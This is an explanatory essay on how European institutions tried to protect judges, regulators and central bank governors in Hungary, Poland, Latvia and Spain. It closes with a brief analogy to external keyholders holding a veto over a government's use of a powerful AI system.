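# How European Bodies Defended Independent Courts and Regulators, and What That Implies for AI Keyholders Abroad

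## The European bodies involved and what each can order

Two separate organisations supervise how European governments treat their courts, regulators and central banks. The European Union (EU) has 27 member states and its own legislation, budget and court. The Council of Europe is a looser organisation of 46 states, including all 27 EU members, and works mainly through a treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights. Both had long conflicts with Hungary after 2010 and with Poland after 2015, when governments with secure majorities in parliament rewrote the rules on who could sit in the highest courts and other supervisory offices, and for how long.

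Three of these bodies have similar names. The European Council is the regular meeting of the EU's heads of state or government. The Council, also an EU body, consists of national ministers and passes laws together with the directly elected European Parliament. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. Its court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court), applies the Convention. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg (the EU Court) rules on EU law.

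### What independence protects

Institutional independence is the legal and practical ability of a court, regulator or central bank to decide without instructions or reprisals from the government. It rests on four protections. Fixed terms prevent the government from creating vacancies when it wants them, and limits on removal prevent it from dismissing officeholders for unwelcome rulings. Secure pay prevents it from putting pressure on them through their salaries. Settled powers stop parliament from leaving them in office with nothing to decide.

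The Convention protects the independence of the Strasbourg Court's own judges. They serve nine years and cannot be re-elected, so they don't need to win support for another term. Only their fellow judges can remove one of them, by a two-thirds majority. The home government nominates three candidates, but the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly chooses among them.

Capture means bringing a formally independent body under the control of those it should check, and it rarely requires an illegal order. Parliament can lower the retirement age for judges, which removes the oldest ones without dismissing them. It can also add seats to a court and fill them, raise the number of judges who must take part in a ruling, move sensitive cases to another court, or decline to vote on nominees. *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) lists all of these among the threats to judicial independence.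 It is a guide to assessing a country's legal order by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional experts. The damage often comes from combining such measures, and the Commission concedes that one taken alone may not breach its standards.

That concession is the government's best defence. Countries change retirement ages for ordinary reasons, and an outside body that examines one law at a time will often find something defensible in it. The defence is stronger when the government holds two-thirds of the seats, as in Hungary after 2010, because it can then amend the constitution too, leaving the national constitutional court with no higher text to test the new law against. Ministers can answer every criticism by saying that voters elected them and parliament followed its procedures. The Venice Commission calls this a "winner-takes-all attitude" and regards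 courts, ombudspersons, electoral commissions and, in some systems, central banks as checks that should not depend on majority rule.

### The European Union

The EU's ordinary legal tool against a member state is the infringement action, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, usually brings. Under Article 258 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), the Commission first hears the state's side and then delivers a reasoned opinion with a deadline. If the state does not comply, the Commission may take it to the EU Court, but a dismissed judge cannot force the Commission to sue. A member state can also sue another under Article 259 after taking the matter to the Commission, though governments seldom do. Agence Europe reported that the Czech Republic sued Poland this way in February 2021 over a lignite mine at Turów, near their border.

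Neither route requires a vote among governments, which is a great advantage when the accused state has allies among them. But individuals cannot use either route. A judge whom the government has pushed out must sue at home and persuade a national court to refer a question of EU law to the EU Court in Luxembourg. Governors of national central banks, however, can challenge their dismissal directly before the EU Court.

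The judges in Luxembourg, one from each member state, decide by majority. If they find an infringement, they declare it, and the state must end it. In this kind of case they do not repeal the law or return anyone to office. If the state does nothing, the Commission can bring a second case, in which it must propose an amount for the state to pay. Under *Article 260*, the EU Court can then impose a lump sum or a recurring penalty. The Commission bases a recurring penalty on the seriousness and duration of the breach and on the state's ability to pay, according to its *Financial sanctions*.

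The EU Court can make an interim order, which binds the state before the final judgment, and can attach a daily fine to it. This power matters more to a threatened judge than the fine at the end, because two rounds of litigation can outlast a term of office.

*Article 280* makes judgments of the EU Court enforceable on the conditions in *Article 299*. But Article 299 concerns payment orders against "persons other than States" and leaves enforcement to national civil procedure, so on a plain reading it provides no way to seize a state's assets to collect a fine. The Commission instead deducts unpaid fines from EU money due to the state, and it recovered €68.5 million from Poland this way over Turów. Poland argued that its later settlement with the Czech Republic had cancelled the debt, but it lost its final appeal in January 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice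 dismisses Poland’s appeal*, 2026).

The Commission used the same method in a dispute about judges. Poland did not pay the daily fines that the EU Court had ordered over its judicial reform, so the Commission deducted about €320.2 million for the period from July 2022 to June 2023, according to a press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union. In February 2025 the General Court, the lower of the two courts in Luxembourg, held that the Commission had a duty to recover the whole sum, Euronews (2025) reported. A government that refuses to pay can therefore still lose the money. But deduction works only if the EU already owes the state money, and Poland is a large recipient of EU farm and regional funds. A deduction also does not change the disputed law or the judge's position.

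The other EU institutions make the political decisions. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the suspension of a state's voting rights, but only after every other government in the European Council has agreed that the state is in serious and persistent breach of the Union's values. Budget conditionality, the withholding of EU money until a state meets stated requirements, has a lower threshold. Under the EU's general conditionality regulation of 2020, the Commission proposes the measure and the Council adopts it by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of the states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament can demand action and must consent to a finding under Article 7, but it cannot order a government to do anything.

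### The Council of Europe

The Strasbourg Court is open to people who cannot bring an infringement action. Any person, group or non-governmental organisation claiming to be the victim of a violation by a member state can apply, and states can also bring cases against each other. But the Convention contains no right to remain in office, so a dismissed judge has to complain that a personal right was breached, such as access to a court or freedom of expression.

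Applicants to the Strasbourg Court must first use up the remedies available at home, which delays the case, and then apply within four months of the final national decision. Where the government has captured the national courts, this rule sends them to judges whose independence is in doubt. The Court does not require remedies that have no prospect of success, but an applicant may have to argue that a remedy is hopeless. A single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible application. Committees of three judges handle questions on which the case law is settled, Chambers of seven hear most of the contested ones, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen hears the most serious.

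When the Strasbourg Court finds a violation, it can award the applicant money ("just satisfaction"). In urgent cases it can also tell a state not to act until the Court has ruled. It cannot strike down a national law. To execute a judgment, the state must restore the applicant's position as far as possible and change the law or practice that caused the breach. According to the Council of Europe's *The supervision process*, the state in principle chooses how to do this, supervised by the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of representatives of all 46 member governments.

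Repairing the harm to one judge is separate from reforming the system. In 2025 the Committee of Ministers ended its supervision of *Mnatsakanyan v. Armenia*, a case about a judge who lost his post and could not have any court review the decision. By then Armenia had amended its constitution and given a new Supreme Judicial Council sole authority to discipline judges. Such a reform protects later judges whether or not the first judge receives a remedy.

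The voting rules make it hard both to close a case and to send it back to court. According to the Council of Europe's *Legal Opinion* (2022), closing a case takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit. If a state refuses to comply, the Committee of Ministers can refer the question back to the Strasbourg Court, but this requires two-thirds of all representatives entitled to sit. With 46 members that is 31 votes, so 16 governments can prevent a referral by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. The *Legal Opinion* addressed a related worry in the EU's negotiations to join the Convention. Negotiators feared that in cases against the EU, its member states could vote together to block any adverse decision. The negotiators' draft would have let a quarter of the representatives trigger a referral in such cases, but kept the two-thirds rule for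 cases against an individual state.

If the Strasbourg Court agrees on referral that a state has failed to comply, it sends the case back to the Committee of Ministers to consider what measures to take, without imposing a fine. It did this in 2022 after Türkiye kept the philanthropist Osman Kavala in prison in defiance of a Strasbourg judgment. The Committee took up his case at every human rights meeting and every ordinary meeting in 2025, but the Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026) still records "deep regret at the lack of concrete progress". The last resort is expulsion, which ends any remaining influence over the state. Russia, which the Council of Europe excluded in 2022, no longer communicates about judgments and owes more than three billion euros in unpaid awards and interest.

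These are the worst cases, and most governments cooperate. The Committee of Ministers closed 949 cases in 2025, including 194 "leading" cases, which require a change in law or practice. But according to the same annual report, 526 leading cases against current member states, about 45 per cent of those pending, had been open for more than five years at the end of the year. A pending case does not prove refusal, since some reforms are hard, but the reason for the delay makes little difference to a judge with a few years left to serve.

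The third body, the Venice Commission, issues non-binding opinions. The government of each participating state appoints one independent expert as a member, but the Council of Europe's *Revised Statute of the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (2002), which uses the body's formal name, forbids members to take instructions. The Commission can examine a country only at the request of that state, one of the Council of Europe's main organs, or an international organisation that takes part in the Commission's work, such as the EU. If one state asks about another and the two do not agree on the request, the matter goes to the Committee of Ministers.

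A government that ignores a Venice Commission opinion breaks no order and faces no fine. But the opinion can count against it later, because both European courts cite the Commission's standards when they decide whether a state has broken the law. The Commission is also the body best placed to speak early, since a government or an international body can ask it about a bill before parliament passes it.

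### Who carries out the orders

None of these bodies has its own police, or officials who could return a dismissed judge to the courtroom, restore her salary and assign her cases. The national administration has to do that. In the Council of Europe's report for 2025, its director general for human rights said that execution of a ruling "is, in the end, the responsibility of each member state". The European bodies can rely on national judges and civil servants who are willing to obey a European ruling over their own minister's objection. They can also make refusal expensive, or damage the government's standing with other governments, investors and voters. Capture directly weakens the first of these, because it replaces the people who might have obeyed.

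### Keyholders for AI systems

A similar problem arises for anyone who wants to stop a government from misusing a powerful AI system. One idea is to give a technical veto to a keyholder, a person or body whose approval is needed before a given AI system or computing cluster can run. For instance, the machines might not start without the keyholder's share of a cryptographic key.

A keyholder inside the country is exposed to the same pressures as a judge there. Parliament can shorten his term or transfer the power of approval to a new office, and the police can arrest him. The proposal is therefore to use an external keyholder, who lives, works and keeps the key outside the country whose government might misuse the system. That government would have no direct power to dismiss or arrest him.

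The judges in Luxembourg and Strasbourg are outsiders in this sense, but they still depend on the governments they rule against to comply. A keyholder's refusal, by contrast, would take effect without anyone's obedience. How much this helps depends on whether the government can bypass the lock on machines in its own territory and whether it can pressure the keyholder's host country.

### Five questions for each instrument

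An expert opinion, a fine and a suspended vote have little in common as legal acts. Five questions make it possible to compare them:

1. **Did it act before the officeholder was gone?** Keeping someone in office is far easier than bringing her back after a successor has taken the chair, with a claim of his own to stay.
2. **Did the person return to office?** Compensation and a favourable judgment do not count here. Nor does a return after the term has expired.
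3. **Did the state change the rule?** A government can reinstate one judge and keep the law that let it remove her. It can also repeal the law once the people it wanted gone have left.
4. **What did refusal cost the government?** The price may be money, votes in the Council or reputation, and the useful comparison is with what the government gained by keeping control of the court or regulator.
5. **Could other governments block the decision?** Where a decision needs unanimity, the accused government has to find only one ally.

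## Venice Commission opinions on Hungary and Poland, 2011–2023

Cameron (2021), in *The role of the Venice Commission in strengthening the Rule of Law*, counts 17 Venice Commission opinions on Hungarian laws and bills between 2011 and 2019, and six on Polish ones between 2016 and 2020. Iain Cameron is a law professor at Uppsala and the Commission's Swedish member, so he knows the procedure from the inside but is not a neutral judge of its results. Several of the Hungarian opinions found nothing contrary to European standards, but the main opinions on the courts were severe. Both governments went ahead with most of what the Commission had criticised.

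### How an opinion is made

The request defines the scope of an opinion, though the Commission decides which issues it must discuss to answer. The Commission interprets "state" broadly, so any state institution can request an opinion within its constitutional powers, including an opposition-controlled parliamentary chamber. Among Council of Europe bodies, the committees of the Parliamentary Assembly request opinions most often, and the country concerned has to accept the review.

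The secretariat proposes a small group of members as rapporteurs, and the Commission's president appoints them. The member from the country under review has no right to join the group and cannot vote on the opinion. The rapporteurs usually spend two days in the country, where they meet officials, opposition politicians, judges' associations and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They depend largely on what these people tell them, because the Commission is not a fact-finding body.

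The Commission holds four plenary sessions a year, and the draft goes to all members and to the government at least two weeks before the session. The government can reply in writing and again in person, and the Commission changes the text if it has misunderstood the law. Members usually adopt an opinion by consensus. Any member can call for a vote, but none can attach a written dissent.

All this takes a few months, which is fast for an international body, but a parliament with a secure majority can act faster. The Commission therefore also has an urgent procedure, which lets it issue an opinion before the plenary endorses it.

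### Hungary, 2011–2013

The governing party Fidesz and its ally KDNP introduced a new constitution in parliament on 14 March 2011 and adopted it on 18 April. The government had asked the Commission for advice beforehand, but only on three technical questions, and the Commission had to answer without a draft of the constitution. The Commission adopted a full opinion in June, two months after the vote, at the request of the Parliamentary Assembly's monitoring committee. But the constitution would not take effect until January 2012, and parliament still had to write the laws on the courts.

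The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the New Constitution of Hungary* (2011) warned about several things that had not yet happened. The Supreme Court was to take back its historical name, the Curia, and the Commission asked whether this would also mean replacing the court's president. The retirement age for judges was to fall from 70 to 62, which would force out around 300 of the most experienced judges within a year and might allow "undue influence on the composition of the judiciary". Parliament also had yet to adopt transitional provisions, and the Commission wrote that these should not serve "as a means to put an end to the term of office" of people elected or appointed under the old constitution.

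Parliament kept the lower retirement age. It also used transitional rules to end the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, whose later case in Strasbourg drew on the Commission's opinions. The Commission had identified the danger six months in advance, before a court could have ruled on it, but parliament was not obliged to follow its advice.

The Venice Commission's main recommendation on independence was that the coming law on the courts should clearly state that the judiciary is independent and include concrete guarantees that courts would run their own administration. Hungary's constitution left these matters to "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change, and it referred to such laws more than 50 times. The Commission objected that a government with two-thirds of the seats could use them to fix its own preferences in law, and that later governments with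 smaller majorities would be unable to change them.

Hungarian voters heard little about the Venice Commission's opinion. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The case of the Hungarian Government with the Venice Commission* (2011) found that there had been no meaningful debate on it in the country. A summary by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, *NGOs analyze Government reactions concerning the Venice Commission’s opinion*, attributed the risk of a false public impression to the lack of an official translation and misleading statements by governing-party politicians. This lack of public awareness was a serious handicap for the Commission, which works mainly through its reputation.

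Hungary's cardinal laws on the judiciary did the opposite of what the Commission had recommended. They gave one person, the president of a new National Judicial Office, control over all significant decisions on appointing, transferring and disciplining judges. In January 2012 the foreign minister asked the Commission to review the laws, in reply to a letter from the Council of Europe's secretary general, according to the Commission's summary of the case.

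The March 2012 opinion was much harsher than the 2011 one. The Commission concluded that the reform contradicted European standards of judicial independence and was also problematic for the right to a fair trial. It called for the office's powers to be cut and put under effective control. It found no material justification for the forced retirements, which by its count would remove between 225 and 270 of about 2,900 judges. It dismissed as unproven the government's argument that younger judges would be more ambitious and could carry a heavier workload.

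This time the government complied in part. Later in 2012 parliament amended both laws to give the National Judicial Council, a body of judges, stronger powers to monitor the president of the office, but it kept the office itself. The Hungarian Government's *Parliament has passed amendments to judicial laws* presents the amendments as a response to the Commission's remarks, but adds that they "did not alter this framework".

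In March 2013 parliament wrote the office into the constitution with the Fourth Amendment. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), adopted that June, objected that the amendment entrenched the office without indicating any checks on it. The opinion also criticised parliament for using constitutional amendments to override Constitutional Court rulings and to shield ordinary policy, such as that on homelessness and student finance, from the court's review.

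The Fifth Amendment, in September 2013, removed the office president's power to move cases between courts but again left the office in place. Parliament substantially strengthened the judges' council only in 2023, when the EU was withholding money.

### Poland, 2016–2020

The Law and Justice party, which won the Polish election of 2015, lacked the majority needed to amend the constitution, so it used ordinary laws. It first targeted the Constitutional Tribunal, which could have struck those laws down. An act of December 2015 raised the number of judges needed for a ruling and required a two-thirds majority among them. The government also refused to publish some of the Tribunal's judgments.

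In March 2016 the Commission warned that crippling the Tribunal would undermine democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It wanted the government to publish the Tribunal's judgments and obey them. A second critical opinion followed in October. Both opinions again came in time, while the Tribunal was still independent. Within months the party had made its own appointee the Tribunal's president. The new president then admitted three judges whom parliament had unlawfully elected, which gave the party's appointees a majority. Cameron writes that the Commission could see that this would happen "sooner or later".

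One of the Venice Commission's December 2017 opinions covered Polish bills on the National Council of the Judiciary and the Supreme Court. Parliament would choose most members of the Council, which has a large say in appointing and promoting judges. Lowering the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65 would remove more than a third of its judges, including its president. The Commission recommended that judges continue to elect their own representatives to the Council and that sitting judges keep the old retirement age. It concluded that the reform let the legislature and the executive interfere in the administration of justice "in a severe and extensive manner". The Polish president signed both bills the same month. The retirements stopped in 2018 because of an interim order from the EU Court.

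By 2020 Poland's governing party had lost control of the Senate, and the Senate's speaker asked the Commission for an urgent opinion on a bill that would punish judges for questioning the status of other judges. In January, while the Senate was still considering the bill, the Commission and the Council of Europe's human rights directorate jointly advised against it and repeated the Commission's 2017 recommendation on the National Council of the Judiciary. The Senate rejected the bill, but the lower house overrode the Senate, and the law took effect in February. The urgent procedure had produced an opinion before the final vote, but the lower house majority did not change its position.

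### How often governments comply

The Council of Europe commissioned an outside evaluation that tried to measure compliance with Venice Commission opinions across all countries. *Evaluation of the European Commission for Democracy through Law (Venice Commission)* (Malan, Guasp Teschendorff and colleagues, 2022) used interviews, two surveys and the Commission's own progress reports. It counted, from the progress reports, the opinions that national law was known to have followed at least to some extent.

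| Year | Requested by member states | Requested by Council of Europe bodies | All opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 8 | 8 of 30 |
| 2019 | 4 of 18 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 25 |
| 2020 | 7 of 25 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 33 |
| Total | 15 of 65 | 4 of 23 | 19 of 88 |

The total is about 22 per cent. The real share could be higher, because the Commission does not systematically follow up its opinions and some reforms take years. But the count includes partial compliance, so the rate of full compliance must be lower than the one in the table.

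Malan and colleagues conclude that opinions have most influence when the state itself has asked for them, but their figures support this only weakly. Over the three years, the rate was 23 per cent for requests from states and 17 per cent for requests from the Council of Europe, though the latter had the higher rate in 2018. Council of Europe bodies also tend to ask about more sensitive laws, which a government would be reluctant to change whoever had asked.

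The Commission's official performance figures look much better. For 2019 it reported 26 opinions reflected in "national legislation or debates", the same number it had delivered on time. But a parliament can debate an opinion and then ignore it, so this indicator is very weak evidence of whether judges kept their posts.

Of the 79 survey respondents from the countries concerned, 23 per cent said their state had applied the recommendations to a large extent and 27 per cent to some extent, while 29 per cent did not know. One complained that important recommendations usually arrive after parliament has passed the act. The evaluators found that most of the Polish laws the Commission had examined remained in force without any change attributable to its opinions.

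Other governments have complied in full. North Macedonia did so in its 2019 law on courts, according to the same evaluation. Cameron offers a convincing reason for the difference. A country that wants to join the EU has a strong financial motive to satisfy the Venice Commission, because the EU relies on its opinions to judge candidates. Hungary and Poland joined in 2004, so they no longer had that motive.

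### Opinions as evidence

Other European institutions could still use an opinion that a government had ignored. In July 2011 the European Parliament voted 331 to 274 to call on Hungary to implement the Venice Commission's recommendations on its constitution, according to Diritti Comparati's *The new Hungarian Constitution and Europe*. The European Commission repeatedly cited the opinions on Poland in its December 2017 proposal to start Article 7 proceedings, and cited them again when it sued Poland. Advocates general, who advise the EU Court's judges, have also cited the Venice Commission.

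National judges could also use the opinions. A Polish court cited the 2017 opinion when it asked the EU Court whether a new disciplinary chamber in the Supreme Court was independent. The Venice Commission had warned that the Polish president would be able to choose almost all of the chamber's members. In 2019 the EU Court set out criteria for independence that match the Commission's concerns, although it did not cite the opinion. The chamber was already operating by then, almost two years after the opinion.

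The EU Court has not treated a Venice Commission opinion as sufficient proof. In 2018 it ruled on when a court may refuse to surrender a suspect to a member state whose judges may not be independent. The refusing court needs objective, reliable, specific and up-to-date information, and the EU Court described the European Commission's Article 7 proposal as particularly relevant. That proposal relied on the Venice Commission, so its opinions counted indirectly.

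The Venice Commission's opinions were also valuable because they could directly examine how Hungary's retirement of judges affected judicial independence. The European Commission also sued Hungary over the retirements, but its case rested on age discrimination.

### Ordinary rules in combination

Hungarian ministers often defended a disputed rule by pointing to another European country that had the same one. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, called the result a "Frankenstate". She argued that each rule works in some democracy, but combining them destroys the checks that made them harmless there.

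In its March 2011 opinion, the Venice Commission accepted limits on who could challenge a law before Hungary's Constitutional Court and on the court's review of laws before they took effect, because neither was contrary to good European practice. It regretted a separate limit on the court's power over budget and tax laws. But Fidesz also added seats to the court and changed how judges were appointed, which let it fill the court with its own choices. Limits on who could challenge a law, which would do little harm to an independent court, mattered more once the government was choosing the judges.

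The Commission answered the ministers' defence directly in its 2013 opinion on the Fourth Amendment. In a passage Cameron quotes, it wrote that a provision does not fit one constitution merely because it exists in another. It reasoned that each constitution balances powers against each other, and that the more power an institution has, the tighter the controls on it must be. The same five rapporteurs had worked on the 2011 opinion, which must have made the accumulation easier to see. The Commission applied this reasoning to Poland in 2017, when it objected to merging the offices of justice minister and prosecutor general. It added that a separate act made matters worse by letting the same minister replace court presidents.

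Cameron defends the Commission by arguing that it cannot simply presume bad faith. If a law contains safeguards, critics need some proof that these will fail, and allegations by NGOs or newspapers may not be enough. The government's own conduct can provide that proof. In 2017 the Commission found that Hungary's reporting rules for foreign-funded NGOs might look acceptable on paper but could be problematic because of a "virulent campaign" by some state authorities against these organisations.

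A more serious limit is that the Commission works only on request, and as of 2020 nobody had asked it to assess all of Fidesz's legal changes together. The political scientist Jan-Werner Müller proposed a separate EU body, a "Copenhagen Commission", that could monitor member states continuously. Cameron replies that Council of Europe bodies have referred worrying laws quickly enough. That answers the complaint about delay, but referring one law promptly does not get the changes reviewed together.

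The Commission revised its Rule of Law Checklist in December 2025. The new version calls for an overall assessment of a country instead of isolated answers to each question, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission*. Kaarlo Tuori, one of the five rapporteurs on Hungary, led the group that drafted the revision.

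## Dismissed regulators and central bankers at the EU Court, 2012–2019

A judgment of the EU Court binds the government, unlike a Venice Commission opinion. To win one against Hungary, the European Commission had to show that the new constitution or the laws around it broke a specific rule of EU law. In January 2012, weeks after the constitution took effect, the European Commission opened three infringement actions, concerning the central bank, the data protection supervisor and the judges. It closed the central bank action before it reached the EU Court.

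The Commission chose to keep all three cases narrow. According to the legal scholar Bonelli's *Infringement Actions 2.0* (2022), it believed it could sue only over measures that fell squarely within EU law. Its president, José Manuel Barroso, left what he regarded as the political side of the Hungarian question to the European Parliament and the Council. The result for each officeholder therefore depended on whether and how EU law protected that office.

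### András Jóri's unfinished term

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor on 29 September 2008, for a term of six years. He conducted prominent investigations into the government's handling of personal data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*. In July 2011 parliament adopted a data protection law that abolished his office at the end of the year and replaced it with a National Authority for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (NAIH). A transitional provision of the constitution ended his term on 31 December 2011, two years and nine months early.

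Parliament had elected Jóri, but the president of the republic appointed the head of the new authority, on the prime minister's proposal, for nine years. They chose Attila Péterfalvi, who had held Jóri's post from 2001 to 2007 (NAIH, 2015).

The European Commission sent its first formal letter on 17 January 2012, less than three weeks after Jóri left. It objected to his removal and to the new law. In the Commission's view, the law offered too many ways to dismiss the new head and gave the president and prime minister a part in doing so. Hungary's parliament amended the law to meet the second objection on 2 April, days before the Commission's deadline. The first result of the case was therefore to make Jóri's successor harder to dismiss.

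Hungary then argued in its defence that it could undo Jóri's removal only by dismissing his successor, Péterfalvi, which would breach the same EU rule again. It said the Commission could not sue over a breach that nobody could lawfully repair. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). It held that how a state complies is a separate question from whether it broke the law, and that a state cannot rely on its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

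The main dispute was over what the EU's 1995 data protection directive meant by requiring supervisory authorities to act "with complete independence". The directive set no term of office and did not mention dismissal. Hungary read the phrase as a ban on instructions, and argued that it mattered little who ran the authority if nobody told it how to decide its cases.

The EU Court agreed that freedom from instructions is essential but held that it is not enough. It had already ruled against Austria, whose supervisory authority was formally part of the civil service and might therefore have appeared partial (Peers, 2014). A supervisor who knows that the government can end his term early may start to decide as it would like without being told to. The judges called this "prior compliance". The threat would last for the whole term, even if the government never carried it out. Complete independence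 therefore had to include the right to serve the full term, unless the state removed the supervisor under rules and safeguards already in force.

Hungary had such rules. Parliament could remove a supervisor by a two-thirds vote, but only on listed grounds, such as a conflict of interest or failing to do the job for more than 90 days. The governing parties had two-thirds of the seats, but none of the grounds applied to Jóri. Hungary had therefore broken the requirement to have a reason for removal, which applied however large the majority was.

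The government also argued that it had changed the model of supervision from a single commissioner to an administrative authority. The EU Court accepted that states may do this. But it found that the two bodies had essentially the same tasks and that the new one had taken over the old one's files, so Hungary should have made transitional arrangements that let Jóri finish his term. For the new authority's tenth anniversary, NAIH's *Report of the Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022) described it as "the heir to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner", which supports the Court's finding.

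The EU Court ruled on 8 April 2014, 27 months after Jóri's removal and less than six months before his term would have ended. No interim order had kept him in office. The court declared that Hungary had broken EU law and ordered it to pay the legal costs. Jóri was not a party to the case, and the judgment did not reinstate or compensate him.

Privacy Laws & Business nevertheless read the ruling as implying that Hungary should reinstate Jóri, because the judges had refused to declare that the breach left Péterfalvi's term unaffected. That was a reasonable reading, but the judgment did not order his reinstatement, and Péterfalvi stayed. He was still president of NAIH in February 2025, more than ten years after the ruling, when he signed its *Report of the Hungarian National Authority for Data Protection* (2025). In a separate Hungarian lawsuit, Jóri claimed that the justice minister had violated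 his personal rights in a speech to parliament. He lost on appeal, according to the Hungarian government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*.

### The judges' retirement case

EU law protected the retired Hungarian judges only indirectly. In November 2012, the EU Court held that the sudden cut in their retirement age broke the EU directive against age discrimination at work (case C-286/12). Such a breach can be remedied with compensation. Hungary offered the judges compensation or reinstatement but did not guarantee them the same position, and many did not return to their former posts. The European Commission had at first also raised the powers of the National Judicial Office and the removal of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, but it dropped both issues before going to court. Bonelli calls the outcome a "Pyrrhic victory" but considers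 the cautious approach understandable, because the EU Court did not recognise a general duty to keep national courts independent until 2018.

### When a reorganisation may end a term

Governments merge and redesign regulators for ordinary reasons, such as saving money, and one official's contract should not be able to prevent this. In *Ormaetxea Garai* (C-424/15), the EU Court considered a reorganisation in a country not accused of dismantling its democracy.

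In 2013 Spain merged its telecoms regulator with several other authorities into a markets and competition commission. Xabier Ormaetxea Garai, a board member of the telecoms regulator, and the regulator's president lost their posts before their terms ended. They sued in the Spanish Supreme Court, which asked the EU Court to interpret the EU's telecoms legislation. That legislation allowed a state to dismiss a regulator's head or board members only if they no longer met the conditions for the job, which national law had to state in advance.

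The EU Court ruled in October 2016 that Spain was free to merge its regulators, as long as the new body was competent and independent and people could appeal against its decisions. But the merger could justify ending the two men's terms early only if Spanish law had rules to ensure that such dismissals did not endanger the regulator's independence. The Spanish court then had to decide what this meant for them.

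Together with the ruling on Jóri, this means a government can lawfully reorganise by waiting until the current terms expire, or by giving the incumbents equivalent posts in the new body until then. It cannot use the reorganisation itself as the reason for removing them. The test is useful because it does not require anyone to prove the government's motive, so it covered both Jóri's case, which looked like retaliation, and the Spanish one, which looked like routine administration.

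Other EU laws now state explicitly the protections that the judges had to infer in Jóri's case. The electricity directive of 2009 gave board members of national energy regulators fixed terms of five to seven years and allowed their removal only for misconduct or because they no longer met the conditions for the post. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, sets a minimum term of four years for members of data protection authorities and allows their dismissal only for serious misconduct or on the same ground of no longer meeting the conditions for the post. A supervisor in Jóri's position would now have a much clearer case, but these laws still do not let a dismissed regulator bring it directly to the EU Court in Luxembourg.

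### The suspension of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs

Governors of national central banks do have this right. Article 14.2 of the Statute of the European System of Central Banks, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, sets a minimum term of five years. A state can relieve a governor from office only if he no longer fulfils the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. The governor or the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) can challenge the decision before the EU Court within two months. These rules matter outside the governor's own country because governors in the euro area sit on that council, which sets interest rates for the currency union.

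Nobody had used this right before 2018. In February of that year Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, on suspicion of bribery, which he denied. It released him on 19 February. He had to post bail and could not leave the country without permission or perform his duties as governor, according to the Latvian-language press release *Tiesa atceļ lēmumu, ar kuru Latvijas Bankas prezidents ir atstādināts no amata* (2019). Both Rimšēvičs and the ECB sued Latvia.

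The ban left Latvia without a voice on the ECB's Governing Council, since only the governor, Rimšēvičs, could name a substitute. In July 2018 the vice-president of the EU Court ordered Latvia to let him appoint one while the case continued. The interim order repaired the damage to the ECB but did not allow Rimšēvičs to resume his work as governor.

Before considering the evidence, the judges had to decide whether Article 14.2 applied, because Latvia had temporarily suspended its governor during a criminal investigation rather than dismissing him. Latvia's lawyers argued that this was a matter for Latvian courts. The EU Court held that even a temporary ban on performing his duties relieved a governor from office, as The Baltic Times' *European Court of Justice annuls decision suspending Bank of Latvia president Rimsevics* (2019) reported. Otherwise, a government could easily have avoided the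 protection by suspending a governor "temporarily" until his term ran out.

The judges required Latvia to supply sufficient indications that Rimšēvičs had engaged in serious misconduct. They did not claim the power to decide whether he was guilty of a crime, or to interfere in the investigation. The documents Latvia sent to the EU Court contained no evidence that met that requirement, so on 26 February 2019, a year and a week after the ban, the Court annulled it.

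The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the anti-corruption bureau's decision only "in so far as it prohibits Mr Rimšēvičs from performing his duties". The judgment did not affect the bail or the criminal case. Rimšēvičs returned to the bank and served until his term ended in December 2019.

### Declaring a breach and annulling a dismissal

The EU Court normally annuls only the acts of EU institutions. In *Rimšēvičs*, it used the special remedy in Article 14.2 for the first time and annulled a national measure directly, as *The Court of Justice annuls a national measure directly to protect ECB independence* stresses. Smits, in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice*, contrasts the governor's direct route to the EU Court with the usual one through a national court.

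The judges could have declared that Latvia had broken the statute and left it to lift the ban, since Article 14.2 says that a governor may refer a decision to the EU Court but does not use the word "annul". They instead annulled the ban, after comparing the article's wording with the treaty article under which they annul EU acts and considering the governor's double role. A state appoints and removes its governor, but he also serves on the decision-making body of an EU institution. That system mixes national and EU law more closely than usual. Tridimas and Lonardo, in *When can a national measure be annulled by the ECJ?*, call the judgment "bold" because it departs from the ordinary division between national and EU power.

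That reasoning makes the remedy hard to extend to other officials. Data protection supervisors and telecoms regulators also work under EU law, but their posts do not give them a seat in an EU institution. Article 14.2 also protects only the governor, so a government that cannot remove him could still try to surround him with deputies and board members it has chosen.

| Remedy | Who grants it | What happens to the post | Example |
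|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a breach | EU Court, usually at the European Commission's request | Nothing until the state acts | Jóri |
| Compensation | The state or a national court | The successor can stay | Hungarian judges who took payment |
| Annulment | EU Court, at the request of the governor or the ECB | The ban loses its legal force | Rimšēvičs |

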